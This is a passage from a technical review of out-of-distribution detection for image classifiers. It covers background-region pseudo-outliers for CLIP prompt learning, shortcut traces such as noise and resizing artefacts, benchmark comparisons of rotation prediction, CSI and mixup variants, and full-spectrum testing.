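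Pei (2023), in *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data*, uses these probabilities to label regions during training. The method labels a region an outlier if its true-class probability is below 5% and in-distribution if it is above 95%, and ignores the regions in between. A second output layer learns to distinguish the two kinds. To score a whole new image, the method applies this layer to the average of all the image's regions.

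Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tune a trained classifier without adding a layer. They select regions in a similar way, with a cutoff of 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and add this penalty to the usual loss:

average over background regions of max(‖z‖ − μ, 0)

‖z‖ is the length of a region's feature vector, and μ is the length below which there is no penalty. Short vectors produce small logits and therefore less confident predictions. With the top probability as the score, fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 92.1% to 96.6% on CIFAR-10, from 79.3% to 88.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 84.6% to 91.7% on ImageNet-100.

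The background patches in these methods come from unaltered photographs, so a network can't reject them by finding seams, noise or a wrong orientation, as it can with altered images. But it can learn to reject grass and sky, which may not help it reject an unfamiliar animal.

### Background regions in vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. To classify a photograph, it compares the image vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt learning leaves CLIP unchanged and replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from a few labelled images. CoOp, the standard method, learns these vectors with an ordinary classification loss.

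Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) noticed in *LoCoOp* that CoOp also pulls the text vector for "dog" towards whatever surrounds the dogs in the training images. Their method divides each image into 196 regions and ranks the thousand ImageNet classes for each one. If the true class isn't in the top 200, the method treats the region as background and trains the region's class probabilities towards uniform.

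The average AUROC over four outlier sets rose from 91.8% for CoOp to 93.5% with 16 images per class, and from 90.3% to 92.1% with one. Treating every region as background made detection worse, as expected, because the training then rejects the objects too. Detection was still much better than with CoOp under a strict rule that counted a region as background only if the true class ranked below 980th, which left about one region per image.

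In *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) look for harder outliers than empty grass. They take 256 random crops of each training image and compare each crop with the phrase for the image's class. They use the 32 most similar crops as ID images and the 32 least similar as outliers. An outlier crop of the dog photograph may contain lawn, a paw or part of an ear.

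The method then learns 100 extra prompts that match the outlier crops, with a penalty that keeps the prompts different from one another. Ideally, one of them comes to mean something like "dog-like", so that a wolf matches it better than it matches "dog". The outlier score is the share of probability on the extra prompts. With four images per class, the average AUROC over three outlier sets was 94.4%, compared with 91.6% for the best method trained on the full dataset. Because it covers those three sets, this average isn't comparable with LoCoOp's. One image per class gave 94.7%, so the additional images didn't help.

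Later work tries to find the background more accurately. In *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize LoCoOp and similar methods for depending heavily on the similarity between image regions and class names, because errors in this similarity put parts of the object among the outliers. Their method, Mambo, learns a separate prompt for the background.

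Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, propose an addition to such methods called FoBoR. It weights background regions by how much they influence the prediction, on the grounds that grass behind a dog is more misleading than a background that rarely occurs with dogs. The weight is:

w = sigmoid(5 × p × r)

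p is the probability of the true class for the whole image, and r is the region's share of CLIP's attention. If 100 background regions share the attention and p is 1, an average region has r = 0.01 and a weight of 0.51. A region with ten times the average attention gets 0.62. The weighting is therefore quite gentle. FoBoR also makes the network less certain about parts of the object that resemble another class, such as a husky's wolf-like ears.

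With 16 images per class, FoBoR lowered LoCoOp's average FPR95 from 30.6% to 28.2%, and the background weights alone lowered it to 28.1%. On near-OOD images, FoBoR raised the AUROC of LoCoOp, Mambo and a third method by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, to between 81.1% and 82.0%.

### Larger gains on scenes than on plants

Background patches resemble some novel images more than others. The next table breaks down two of the results by outlier set. Ye and colleagues started from an ImageNet-100 classifier. The two rows for that classifier share a scoring rule, as do the two rows for CLIP.

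| Method | Plants | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.4% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| With background penalty | 94.2% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| CLIP with CoOp, 16 images per class | 96.6% | 92.7% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| CLIP with LoCoOp, 16 images per class | 96.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% | 90.2% |

Both methods improved on scenes and textures but hardly changed on plants. The already high AUROC on plants only partly explains this, because FPR95 worsened from 30.6% to 34.6% with the background penalty and from 14.6% to 16.1% with LoCoOp. Learning to discount backgrounds may help a network detect a photograph of a forest, which looks much like the background of a photograph of a deer. It may help less with a close-up of an unfamiliar flower, because discounting the surrounding leaves still leaves an object in the middle, as in many training images.

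Pei's method is an exception. On plants, with all of ImageNet as the training set, it lowered FPR95 from 55.0% to 14.8%. The 55.0% comes from scoring an ordinary network by its top probability. The best alternative score for an ordinary network reached 27.4%, so the method's advantage is smaller but still considerable. One possible reason is that Pei also trains the second layer on object regions as positive examples, which may help it learn what familiar objects look like.

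### When the background is evidence

All these methods assume that the background carries no information about the class. Miyai and colleagues found weak evidence that this isn't quite true. With 16 images per class, LoCoOp's classification accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 72.1% for CoOp. They suggest that grass helps to identify some dogs and that LoCoOp learns to ignore it. The reasoning is sound, but the drop is small, and with one image per class LoCoOp was more accurate than CoOp (66.9% compared with 66.2%).

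Whether the classifier should ignore the grass depends on where it will be used. If future photographs come from the same source as the training data, grass will still tend to appear with dogs, and ignoring it makes a distant or half-hidden dog harder to recognise. If the classifier is used in a city where dogs sit on pavements, relying on grass leads to mistakes.

The assumption fails more clearly when one class's background is another class's subject. ImageNet has classes for "lakeside" and "seashore". In a photograph labelled as a duck, LoCoOp is likely to treat the water as background and train the water's probability for "lakeside" down towards 0.001. In a photograph labelled "lakeside", water is the main evidence for the label, and the ordinary loss pushes that probability up, so the two loss terms conflict on a class the model is supposed to know.

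Small objects cause the same conflict. If a dog photograph also shows a tennis ball, which is another ImageNet class, the region containing the ball may get a low probability for "dog" and become an outlier. ASCOOD also has this problem because its gradient follows the label. It damages the dog and leaves the ball intact, so training penalises the network for correctly recognising the ball.

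## When does the model learn only to spot the transformation?

The process that makes a pseudo-outlier usually leaves a trace, and a network may learn to detect only that trace. Random noise is the clearest example because it leaves a trace in every small patch of the image.

### Noise is too easy to recognise

When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images for outlier exposure, the classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new outliers no better than before. They limit this conclusion to complex training images, so noise might still work on simpler ones.

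The pattern is easy to learn because added noise can greatly increase the differences between neighbouring pixels. If two neighbouring pixels have values a and b, and the program adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each, the expected squared difference between them rises from (a − b)² to (a − b)² + 2σ². In a patch of sky, neighbouring pixels might differ by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the expected squared difference from 0.0001 to 0.0201, about 200 times as much. A filter in the network's first layer can detect this increase without any information about what the picture shows.

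Zhao and colleagues later tested noisy copies as outliers when they compared other methods with LCVD, their method of averaging ten images. One of these methods, POEM, selects the outliers nearest the boundary of the known data and trains on those. These are average AUROCs over eight outlier sets:

| Training set | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure, noisy copies | POEM, noisy copies | LCVD |
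|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 78.1% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| House numbers | 92.7% | 92.1% | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 75.1% | 73.0% | 74.6% | 78.6% |

With noisy copies, outlier exposure did slightly worse than no treatment on all three training sets. The ideal classifier for this loss would show no change, because a clean photograph of a teapot doesn't look like any of the noisy images. The larger drop on Mini-ImageNet could be real harm, because the loss treats a lightly noised picture of a dog as an outlier even though it still shows a dog.

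Zhao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they tested outlier exposure with a kind of outlier that outlier exposure's inventors had already found useless. The table is therefore poor evidence about outlier exposure with real images, but better evidence about noise, because two groups with different interests got the same result. POEM's gain of 1.8 points on house numbers suggests that selecting the right noisy copies can help a little.

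### The test images can have traces too

A detector that has learned only to spot noise should do badly on clean photographs of novel objects, so a good benchmark should expose it. Two of the most popular test sets for CIFAR models, which contain resized pictures from LSUN and ImageNet, hid this weakness instead. Tack and colleagues found artificial noise in both, which they attribute to an incorrect resizing procedure.

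A common fault in shrinking images is to skip most of the original pixels. When a program shrinks an image to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel should be the average of a block of 64 old ones. If the program reads only a few of the 64, fine detail remains as speckle.

To show how much this matters, Tack and colleagues built a detector that knows nothing about objects. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation (TV), and compares the sum with the average for the training images:

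score(x) = |TV(x) − average TV of the training images|

They also made new versions of the two test sets with a correct resizing function. The table compares this smoothness score with three networks trained on labelled CIFAR-10:

| Outliers | Smoothness score | Ordinary classifier | Contrastive, no rotated copies | CSI, upright image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original | 95.7% | 90.7% | 92.8% | 96.3% |
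| LSUN, repaired | 44.1% | 87.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet, original | 90.5% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet, repaired | 52.8% | 87.4% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| House numbers | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 88.6% | 90.5% |

The smoothness score beat the ordinary classifier by five points on the original LSUN set and came within a point of CSI, but it did worse than chance on the repaired set. Anyone who tested only on the original set could have concluded that the score was excellent at detecting novelty, when it was detecting noise.

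CSI also lost some of its advantage. On the original sets, adding rotated copies to contrastive training raised AUROC by 3.5 points for LSUN and 4.8 for ImageNet. On the repaired sets, the gains were 0.5 and 1.9 points. The rotated copies seem to have helped partly by making the network more sensitive to the artefacts.

Networks trained without class labels lost more. A network that only predicts rotations fell from 89.2% to 77.7% on LSUN and from 90.5% to 83.2% on ImageNet. CSI fell from 97.5% to 90.3% on LSUN and from 97.6% to 93.3% on ImageNet. CSI's lead over the rotation predictor grew on the repaired sets, so the artefacts can't explain why CSI did better.

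Some of these drops may have occurred because the repaired sets contain different pictures. Tack and colleagues drew new random images from LSUN and from a thirty-class subset of ImageNet, leaving out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Still, the smoothness score collapsed, which shows that the speckle had made the original sets easy. The same fault may have inflated the results for Techapanurak and colleagues' soft labels, which did far better on resized test sets than on CIFAR-10.

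### Where the traces come from

Rotating images by 90 degrees works well partly because it moves pixels without changing their values. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, chose these rotations partly because a program can make them by flipping the image and swapping its rows and columns. They point out that resizing, by contrast, leaves artefacts that a network easily detects.

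Rotations by other angles leave traces too. After a turn of 45 degrees, most of the new pixels fall between old ones, so the program has to interpolate, usually by averaging neighbours. If every original pixel has independent camera noise with variance σ², a new pixel that lands exactly on an old one keeps that variance, but one that lands in the middle of four old ones is their average and has variance σ²/4. The noise then grows and shrinks in a regular pattern across the picture. Turning a square picture by 45 degrees also leaves about 17% of its frame empty, at the corners, which the program has to fill.

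Gidaris and colleagues trained networks to predict either four or eight rotation angles, then trained an object classifier on each network's features. Adding the four diagonal angles lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.06% to 88.51%. Interpolation in the diagonal rotations may be responsible, but the drop is small, and eight angles are also harder to tell apart than four.

CSI's shuffled images are made of tiles cut from an even grid with no gaps, so broken lines at the tile edges can reveal the shuffling. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, met a similar problem when they trained a network to work out where one patch of a photograph lies relative to another. Lines and textures that continue from one patch to the next reveal the answer, so the researchers left a gap of half a patch between patches and moved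 each one at random by up to seven pixels.

Doersch and colleagues also considered training a network to spot a patch pasted in from another photograph. They rejected the task as trivial, because differences in colour and lighting would be enough to reveal the patch. They didn't test this prediction, but CutMix makes the same kind of image, so the prediction is a good reason to doubt that a network trained to reject CutMix images has to recognise either object.

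Their network then learned to use a cue they had not expected. Camera lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the picture shrinks towards the centre relative to the red and blue parts. This leaves a thin coloured fringe whose direction shows where on the lens a patch came from. To measure the effect, they trained a network to predict a patch's position in the photograph. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321, eliminating a little over half of the network's advantage.

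These fringes are a risk for shuffled tiles, since a tile from the left edge keeps its left-edge fringes in its new position. They should matter less for rotation. A lens is roughly symmetrical around its centre, so turning a whole, uncropped photograph leaves the pattern of fringes roughly unchanged.

Blur, compression and averaging leave traces too, in the form of missing detail or contrast.

Mirroring a picture can leave a trace even though it only moves pixels. A typical camera sensor records one colour per pixel, and software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. The camera then usually compresses the picture as a JPEG. *Visual Chirality* (2020) shows that mirroring a picture before either step, or before both, gives a different result from mirroring it afterwards. Random cropping hides the difference when only one of the steps is present, but not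 when both are. People can't see the remaining trace, but a neural network might detect it.

Flips can leave easily detected artefacts in photographs straight from a camera, despite the claim that they leave none, and quarter turns probably do too. The problem should matter less for CIFAR, because its thumbnails were shrunk from much larger pictures.

### Networks use the traces they find

Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) studied this behaviour most directly in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. They trained a network to predict the rotation of CIFAR-10 images after adding an obvious clue to each one. The clue was a small arrow near the corner in one experiment and a slight shift between the colour channels in another. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to name the objects from its features.

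Without a planted clue, the classifier was right 81.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 17.8% with the arrow and 19.3% with the colour shift, compared with 10% for guessing. The pictures still contained everything needed to learn about dogs and trucks, but the network could solve the rotation task using the clue, so it learned very little else.

Their remedy is a second, smaller network called a lens, which edits each image before the main network receives it. The lens learns to make the rotation task harder while changing the image as little as possible:

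lens loss = −(rotation loss) + λ × Σ‖x − L(x)‖²

L(x) is the edited image, and λ sets the penalty for changing pixels. Clues that the main network learns easily tend to be easy for the lens to find and remove. With the lens, accuracy recovered to 76.8% for the arrow and 73.5% for the colour shift.

The lens also improved features learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no planted clues. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 48.6% for rotation and from 37.2% to 40.9% for shuffled tiles. The larger gain for shuffling would be expected if shuffling leaves more traces, and the lens's edits also fit this explanation. For rotation, the lens hid the heads and feet of animals, but also text and watermarks in the corners. For shuffling, it mainly changed colours near the borders of the image and blurred edges, which suggests that the network had been matching colours across neighbouring tiles.

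The shortcuts a model can use depend on the images as well as the task. When Minderer and colleagues trained on frames from YouTube videos, the lens reacted more strongly to overlaid text and to straight horizontal and vertical edges, perhaps because many videos have black bars. So a transformation that works on one collection can fail on another that has captions.

These experiments measured how well the features identify known objects, not how well they detect novel ones. An easy cue can also be useful. An animal's head, for example, is an easy clue to rotation and a useful part to recognise. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) makes a milder version of this point about matching patterns across patch borders. It treats constant reliance on that cue as a problem, but suggests the cue might help form low-level features.

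### What helps detection carry over to real novelty

Variety helps, because a rule that fits one kind of outlier often fails on another. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on real outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The average area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, rose from 78.5% with ten outlier classes to 85.1% with thirty, then barely changed as more were added (85.3% with fifty).

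A narrow set of outliers can still work surprisingly well. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained networks to separate one familiar class from real outliers. With only 256 random outlier images, an ordinary two-class network beat CSI on thirty ImageNet classes. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that aren't cars, even though the test contained no beavers.

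Detectors trained with unaltered photographs as outliers needed more of them when the in-distribution data contained many classes, as it does for most classifiers. Variety helps less when the outliers are altered images, because the network can still identify them by checking only whether a picture has been altered. Adding more types of corruption sometimes made detection worse.

Pseudo-outliers that stay close to the training data also help by removing crude differences that would otherwise solve the task. Liznerski and colleagues used random web photographs as outliers to detect defects in the industrial products of MVTec-AD. They reached an AUROC of only about 70%, while the best specialised method scored about 99%, and adding more web photographs hardly helped. A network can tell a screw from a cat without noticing a damaged thread, so CutPaste's small local changes suit these images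 better.

Outliers don't always need to resemthe training data, though. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers on ordinary web photographs, which look nothing like digits, and its AUROC for detecting icons and emoji rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. Giving more weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of the most difficult novel images but slightly weakened detection of simple ones such as noise. When Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single outlier image to train on, images with colours like those of the familiar class appeared more often among the worst. A single nearby image may help the network learn only a small part of the boundary.

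It also helps if the transformation leaves no fixed trace, as Minderer and colleagues' planted arrows show. But the obviousness of the trace doesn't reliably predict whether a transformation is useful. On textures, rotation was useless although it left no obvious trace, and noise was useful although it left one. When blurred copies helped Choi and Chung's detector reject house numbers, the network may have learned only to detect blur, which the house numbers happened to share.

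The strongest argument for rotation is that the network often has to use the object's shape to solve the task. Gidaris and colleagues found that their rotation network was most active around eyes, noses, tails and heads, much like a network trained to name objects. But a network can also use other cues, such as the watermarks that Minderer and colleagues' lens covered up, or the human faces that helped Sohn and colleagues' network work out which way up pictures of pets should be.

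There is a further difficulty, even when the network does use shape. Gidaris and colleagues trained a rotation network with five blocks of layers and tested how well the features from each block identify CIFAR-10 objects:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.8% | 86.8% | 74.5% | 50.4% |

The middle layers contain a lot of information about what the object is, but the final block has discarded much of it. Gidaris and colleagues suppose that the later features become specific to rotation. This is plausible because the network only has to output one of four angles, and the correct answer is the same for a dog and a horse rotated by the same angle. A detector that uses only the final output can therefore miss novelty that the middle layers would reveal. This loss of information may also explain why rotation works better alongside a second task, such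 as predicting the class or telling individual photographs apart, since the second task trains the later layers to keep that information.

For Salehi and colleagues, as for Yoo and colleagues, the main condition is that the alteration should match the real anomalies. That is sound advice for factory defects, where a developer can imitate a scratch. It seems too strict for novel objects, since training on rotated dogs helps a network detect a teapot even though a rotated dog doesn't resemble one. Rejecting the altered image has to require the same kind of information as rejecting the real anomaly. If a network must learn how a dog's parts fit together to reject the rotated copy, it can use that knowledge when it classifies a teapot.

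### How to check a detector for shortcuts

Nobody can read off from the training loss which cue a network has learned, but a few tests narrow it down.

Testing a detector on a family of alterations it wasn't trained on can show whether it has learned only to spot the transformation. The training and test families should differ in kind, because a network trained on Gaussian noise may well recognise speckle noise by the same cue. A detector that rejects only the alterations it trained on has learned the traces they leave. If it rejects every altered picture but accepts clean pictures of novel objects, it has probably learned to check whether a picture is unaltered.

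CSI passes this test fairly well. It trained on rotated copies and never on blends, yet with scores averaged over four angles, its AUROC on blends of two CIFAR-10 images was 4.7 points higher than an ordinary classifier's. The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, on CIFAR-100, which consists of unaltered photographs. A network that had learned only to detect alterations would have gained more on the blends.

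One test is to evaluate the model on near-OOD images. For a CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 is a good choice because the smoothness score performs close to chance on it. The baseline is the same network trained without pseudo-outliers.

A developer with a private collection can run a similar test without finding new images by leaving one known class out of training, along with all the pseudo-outliers made from it, and using its photographs as the novel images. These come from the same camera and went through the same processing as the training images, so the model can't detect them by a difference in format. The developer should repeat this with several classes, since some are much easier to detect than others.

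Researchers can repair the test images by starting from the full-size originals and putting the familiar and novel pictures through the same cropping, resizing and compression. They can then run the smoothness score, which takes a few lines of code. Tack and colleagues flagged test sets as easy to detect when this score exceeded 80%. A high score doesn't always mean that the images need repair. Pictures of house numbers also exceed 80%, probably because they really are smooth, and no repair will change that. They are a weak test of whether a CIFAR-10 model recognises unfamiliar objects.

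A low smoothness score doesn't rule out other artefacts in a test set. The score measures only one property, and a colour cast or compression pattern could still separate the in-distribution images from the outliers.

A developer could find out which pixels drive the detector's score by using Minderer and colleagues' lens, an image-editing network that works with most training tasks. The lens would be trained to make pseudo-outliers pass as familiar with as little editing as possible. If it smooths over the seams in a shuffled image of a dog, the detector relies on seams. If it has to redraw the head, the detector relies at least partly on shape. The lens can leave a broad colour cue in place even when the detector depends on it, because the penalty for editing is large when a slight colour change covers the whole image.

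Filtering the images can reveal broad cues of that kind. Liznerski and colleagues removed either the fine detail or the broad pattern from all training and test images, then repeated their search for the best single outlier image. They used a method that gathers familiar images around one point in feature space and pushes the outlier away. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 77.7% with unfiltered images, 77.5% without the fine detail and 68.8% without the broad pattern.

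The filter that removed fine detail kept only a 4-by-4 block of the 32-by-32 frequency values that describe each colour channel, which leaves little more than soft patches of colour. The detector's performance barely fell, so it is very unlikely to have been recognising heads or wheels. Its training outlier was a real photograph, so it had no transformation to spot. Colour and rough layout alone can produce a respectable AUROC on this kind of test, so a developer should run the same filters on a network trained without outliers before concluding that the pseudo-outliers caused a shortcut.

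## How well do these methods do under common tests, and what do they cost?

Comparing a method with an untreated network is fair only if both are tested on the same images and neither was tuned on them. Most papers choose their own outlier sets, networks and training schedules, so their figures are hard to compare. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues removes many of these differences. For CIFAR, they trained a ResNet-18 with each method and averaged three runs. They tuned detectors on separate validation outliers, whose classes don't appear in the test, and left out the resized image sets whose artefacts had made detection look easy.

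### One network, one set of outliers

These are their AUROCs on near-OOD and far-OOD images, with accuracy on the known classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | Accuracy | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 88.0% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 76.4% | 88.4% | 76.0% |
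| CSI | 89.5% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 71.5% | 66.3% | 61.6% |
| Real outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 76.8% |

On CIFAR-10, rotation prediction improved detection of both near-OOD and far-OOD images without reducing accuracy, and on far-OOD images it did slightly better than using real outliers. On CIFAR-100, it gained 10.6 points on far-OOD images but lost 3.8 on near-OOD ones. Mohseni and colleagues had also found rotation a poor choice for CIFAR-100. Averaging the two groups would hide the loss, which matters most to users who expect new objects that resemble the known ones.

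LogitNorm gets the CIFAR-10 gain without using altered images. It rescales the logits to a fixed length during training, and it scored 92.3% on near-OOD and 96.7% on far-OOD images. The near-OOD figure for real outliers on CIFAR-100 is somewhat inflated because the training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets.

In the table, CSI lost 4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost 16 on CIFAR-100, although in Tack and colleagues' own tests it classified CIFAR-10 images more accurately than ordinary training did. Mohseni and colleagues retrained CSI on CIFAR-100, and with a single upright image it averaged 77.6% over their six outlier sets, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 76.8%. The CSI network in the table misclassified 38% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so it was probably trained for too short a time or with unsuitable settings.

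A shared benchmark can contain faulty implementations too. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results, Gram, a detector that checks correlations between a network's features, was among the weakest, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used the same benchmark software but with a version of Gram that follows the original code, and Gram ranked second of 21 detectors. The CSI row is therefore better evidence that CSI is hard to reproduce than that its approach doesn't work.

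The benchmark doesn't include any classifier trained to give a uniform output on corrupted or blended training images. The evidence for those methods still comes from their inventors' own tests.

### Larger images, smaller gains

For ImageNet and a 200-class subset of it, the benchmark also covers RegMixup, which trains on blends but keeps a separate loss on clean images:

| Training | 200 classes, near | 200 classes, far | Accuracy | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Accuracy |
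|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 83.3% | 90.1% | 86.4% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| Rotation prediction | 81.6% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 90.0% | 76.6% |
| RegMixup | 84.1% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 77.0% | 86.3% | 76.7% |
| Real outlier exposure | 84.8% | 89.0% | 85.8% | – | – | – |

Rotation prediction again helped mainly on far-OOD images. RegMixup gained about a point or less everywhere, but it never made results worse with the top probability as the score.

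On full ImageNet, a better scoring rule, ASH, helped more than either method. ASH removes most of the values in a late layer of a trained network and simplifies the rest. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the ordinary classifier without retraining and got 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues' best near-OOD result on ImageNet, 82.2%, combined ASH with AugMix, which blends a photograph with altered copies of itself and keeps the class label instead of treating the blend as an outlier. They suggest that this variety makes a network rely less on superficial patterns that novel images may share. AugMix is designed to keep images looking natural, so the result doesn't contradict the use of strong alterations as outliers. But developers should try label-keeping alterations first, since AugMix also raised accuracy.

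### A more accurate classifier can be a worse detector

ASH's performance depended on the network. On the 200-class set, it scored 82.4% on near-OOD images with the ordinary classifier but 79.4% with RegMixup. Krumpl and colleagues studied this dependence by testing 21 detectors on each of 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50s, using eight outlier sets. None of the classifiers was trained to reject inputs, and blended images were used as ordinary training images with mixed labels.

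The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists averages over all detectors and outlier sets, including these:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 88.1% | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 58.9% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

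TorchVision 2, a training recipe from a widely used software library, combines mixup and CutMix with other techniques. It produced the most accurate of the 56 classifiers but one of the worst at out-of-distribution detection. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) reports the same pattern in the library's second-generation models.

Blending seems to hurt detection by pushing the network's outputs closer together. With the largest logit as the score and photographs of plants as outliers, FPR95 was 30.6% for the original recipe, 57.7% for mixup and 70.9% for CutMix. This fits the earlier explanation that mixup lowers confidence on both familiar and novel images. Detectors that clip or reshape large feature values were affected most, because networks trained with blending produce fewer large values. Detectors that measure distances or correlations between features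 were affected less.

The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the training recipe alone and 7% for the detector alone. A claim about pseudo-outliers that rests on one scoring rule may therefore not hold for others. For example, RegMixup looks helpful in Zhang and colleagues' tests with the top probability but slightly harmful when averaged over 21 detectors.

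The study also weakens the case for using accuracy as a guide. Among networks less accurate than the original, detection tended to improve with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38), but among more accurate ones the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Mohseni and colleagues' procedure, which chooses transformations by classification loss, worked in their CIFAR-10 test but may not keep working as accuracy rises.

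### Do large pretrained models still need them?

A developer can also start from a model pretrained on a huge collection of images. Zhang and colleagues compared three networks of the same size on ImageNet: one trained only on ImageNet, CLIP, and DINOv2. DINOv2 was pretrained without labels, and they added a simple classifier to it. It beat the ImageNet-trained network in every detection test and in classification. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

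These models used no pseudo-outliers, so the comparison sets a higher baseline but doesn't show whether pseudo-outliers would improve on it. More direct evidence comes from methods that use background regions as outliers for CLIP. They show that pseudo-outliers can still help a pretrained model, but the gains are small. LoCoOp raised the average AUROC by less than two points, and FoBoR's refinement added less than half a point on near-OOD images.

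Another problem with testing pretrained models is that they may have already seen the outliers. CLIP has almost certainly seen captioned pictures of teapots, so a test with teapots measures whether it can detect that none of the listed classes fits, not how it responds to something it has never seen. Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet for this reason.

### A known dog, photographed sideways

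A model trained to treat rotated or noisy images as unfamiliar may reject a known object photographed sideways or in fog. Standard tests don't detect this problem because their in-distribution images are all ordinary photographs.

Full-spectrum testing counts such a refusal as an error. Zhang and colleagues expand the usual ImageNet test images with 10,000 corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles such as paintings, and newly collected photographs. They leave the outliers unchanged.

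Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. The ordinary classifier, using its top probability as the score, fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups and then chooses within them, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

The drop is worse than it looks. The familiar set contains 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 added ones, and the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two parts:

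60.8% ≈ (45 × 76.0% + 50 × A) / 95

This gives an A of about 47%, so the classifier was slightly more likely to rate a changed picture of a known class as unfamiliar than a clean picture of a novel class. The same calculation gives 47% for RegMixup and 50% for AugMix, so RegMixup's half-point gain on this test comes almost entirely from the ordinary photographs.

These networks were not trained to reject altered images. A network trained to do so would probably reject even more of them, at least for the alterations it trained on. The risk depends on the training target. Training a network to give every class equal probability on foggy dog images teaches it to reject them, whereas Mohseni and colleagues' class heads learn to classify them as dogs. For rotated photos, software can often avoid the problem by reading the orientation the camera recorded and turning the picture upright first.

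Some refusals in this test are good decisions, though. The ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 76.2% to 54.4% on the combined set, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the added pictures. A system that refused exactly the pictures it would have misclassified would be very useful, but full-spectrum testing would penalise each of those refusals. The test is most informative when the developer also counts how many of the refused pictures the classifier would have got right.

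Whether a changed image counts as an outlier also depends on the application. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, divides one collection of tissue images into familiar, shifted but still familiar, and near-OOD sets, and uses tissue slides stained with AgNOR as a far-OOD set. A laboratory that changes its stain would have to decide whether the model should keep classifying images or reject them as outliers.

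### When fog covers everything

In a different test, with CIFAR-10 as the training set, Mohseni and colleagues applied the same distortion, at the same strength, to both the familiar and the novel test images. They repeated this for fifteen types of distortion at five strengths. Outlier exposure and rotation prediction, which rely on the classifier's outputs, each lost more than 14 points of AUROC on average. Two detectors that compare a new image's features with those of the training images lost much less. Gram lost 4.2 points, and Mahalanobis, which measures the distance to each class's typical features, lost 5.2.

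Mahalanobis had an advantage in this comparison because Mohseni and colleagues tuned it on distorted outliers. Neither Mahalanobis nor Gram is a safe general choice. On clean CIFAR-100 images, Gram reached 79.0%, compared with 91.9% for rotation prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Mahalanobis scored 55.4% on near-OOD images for ImageNet.

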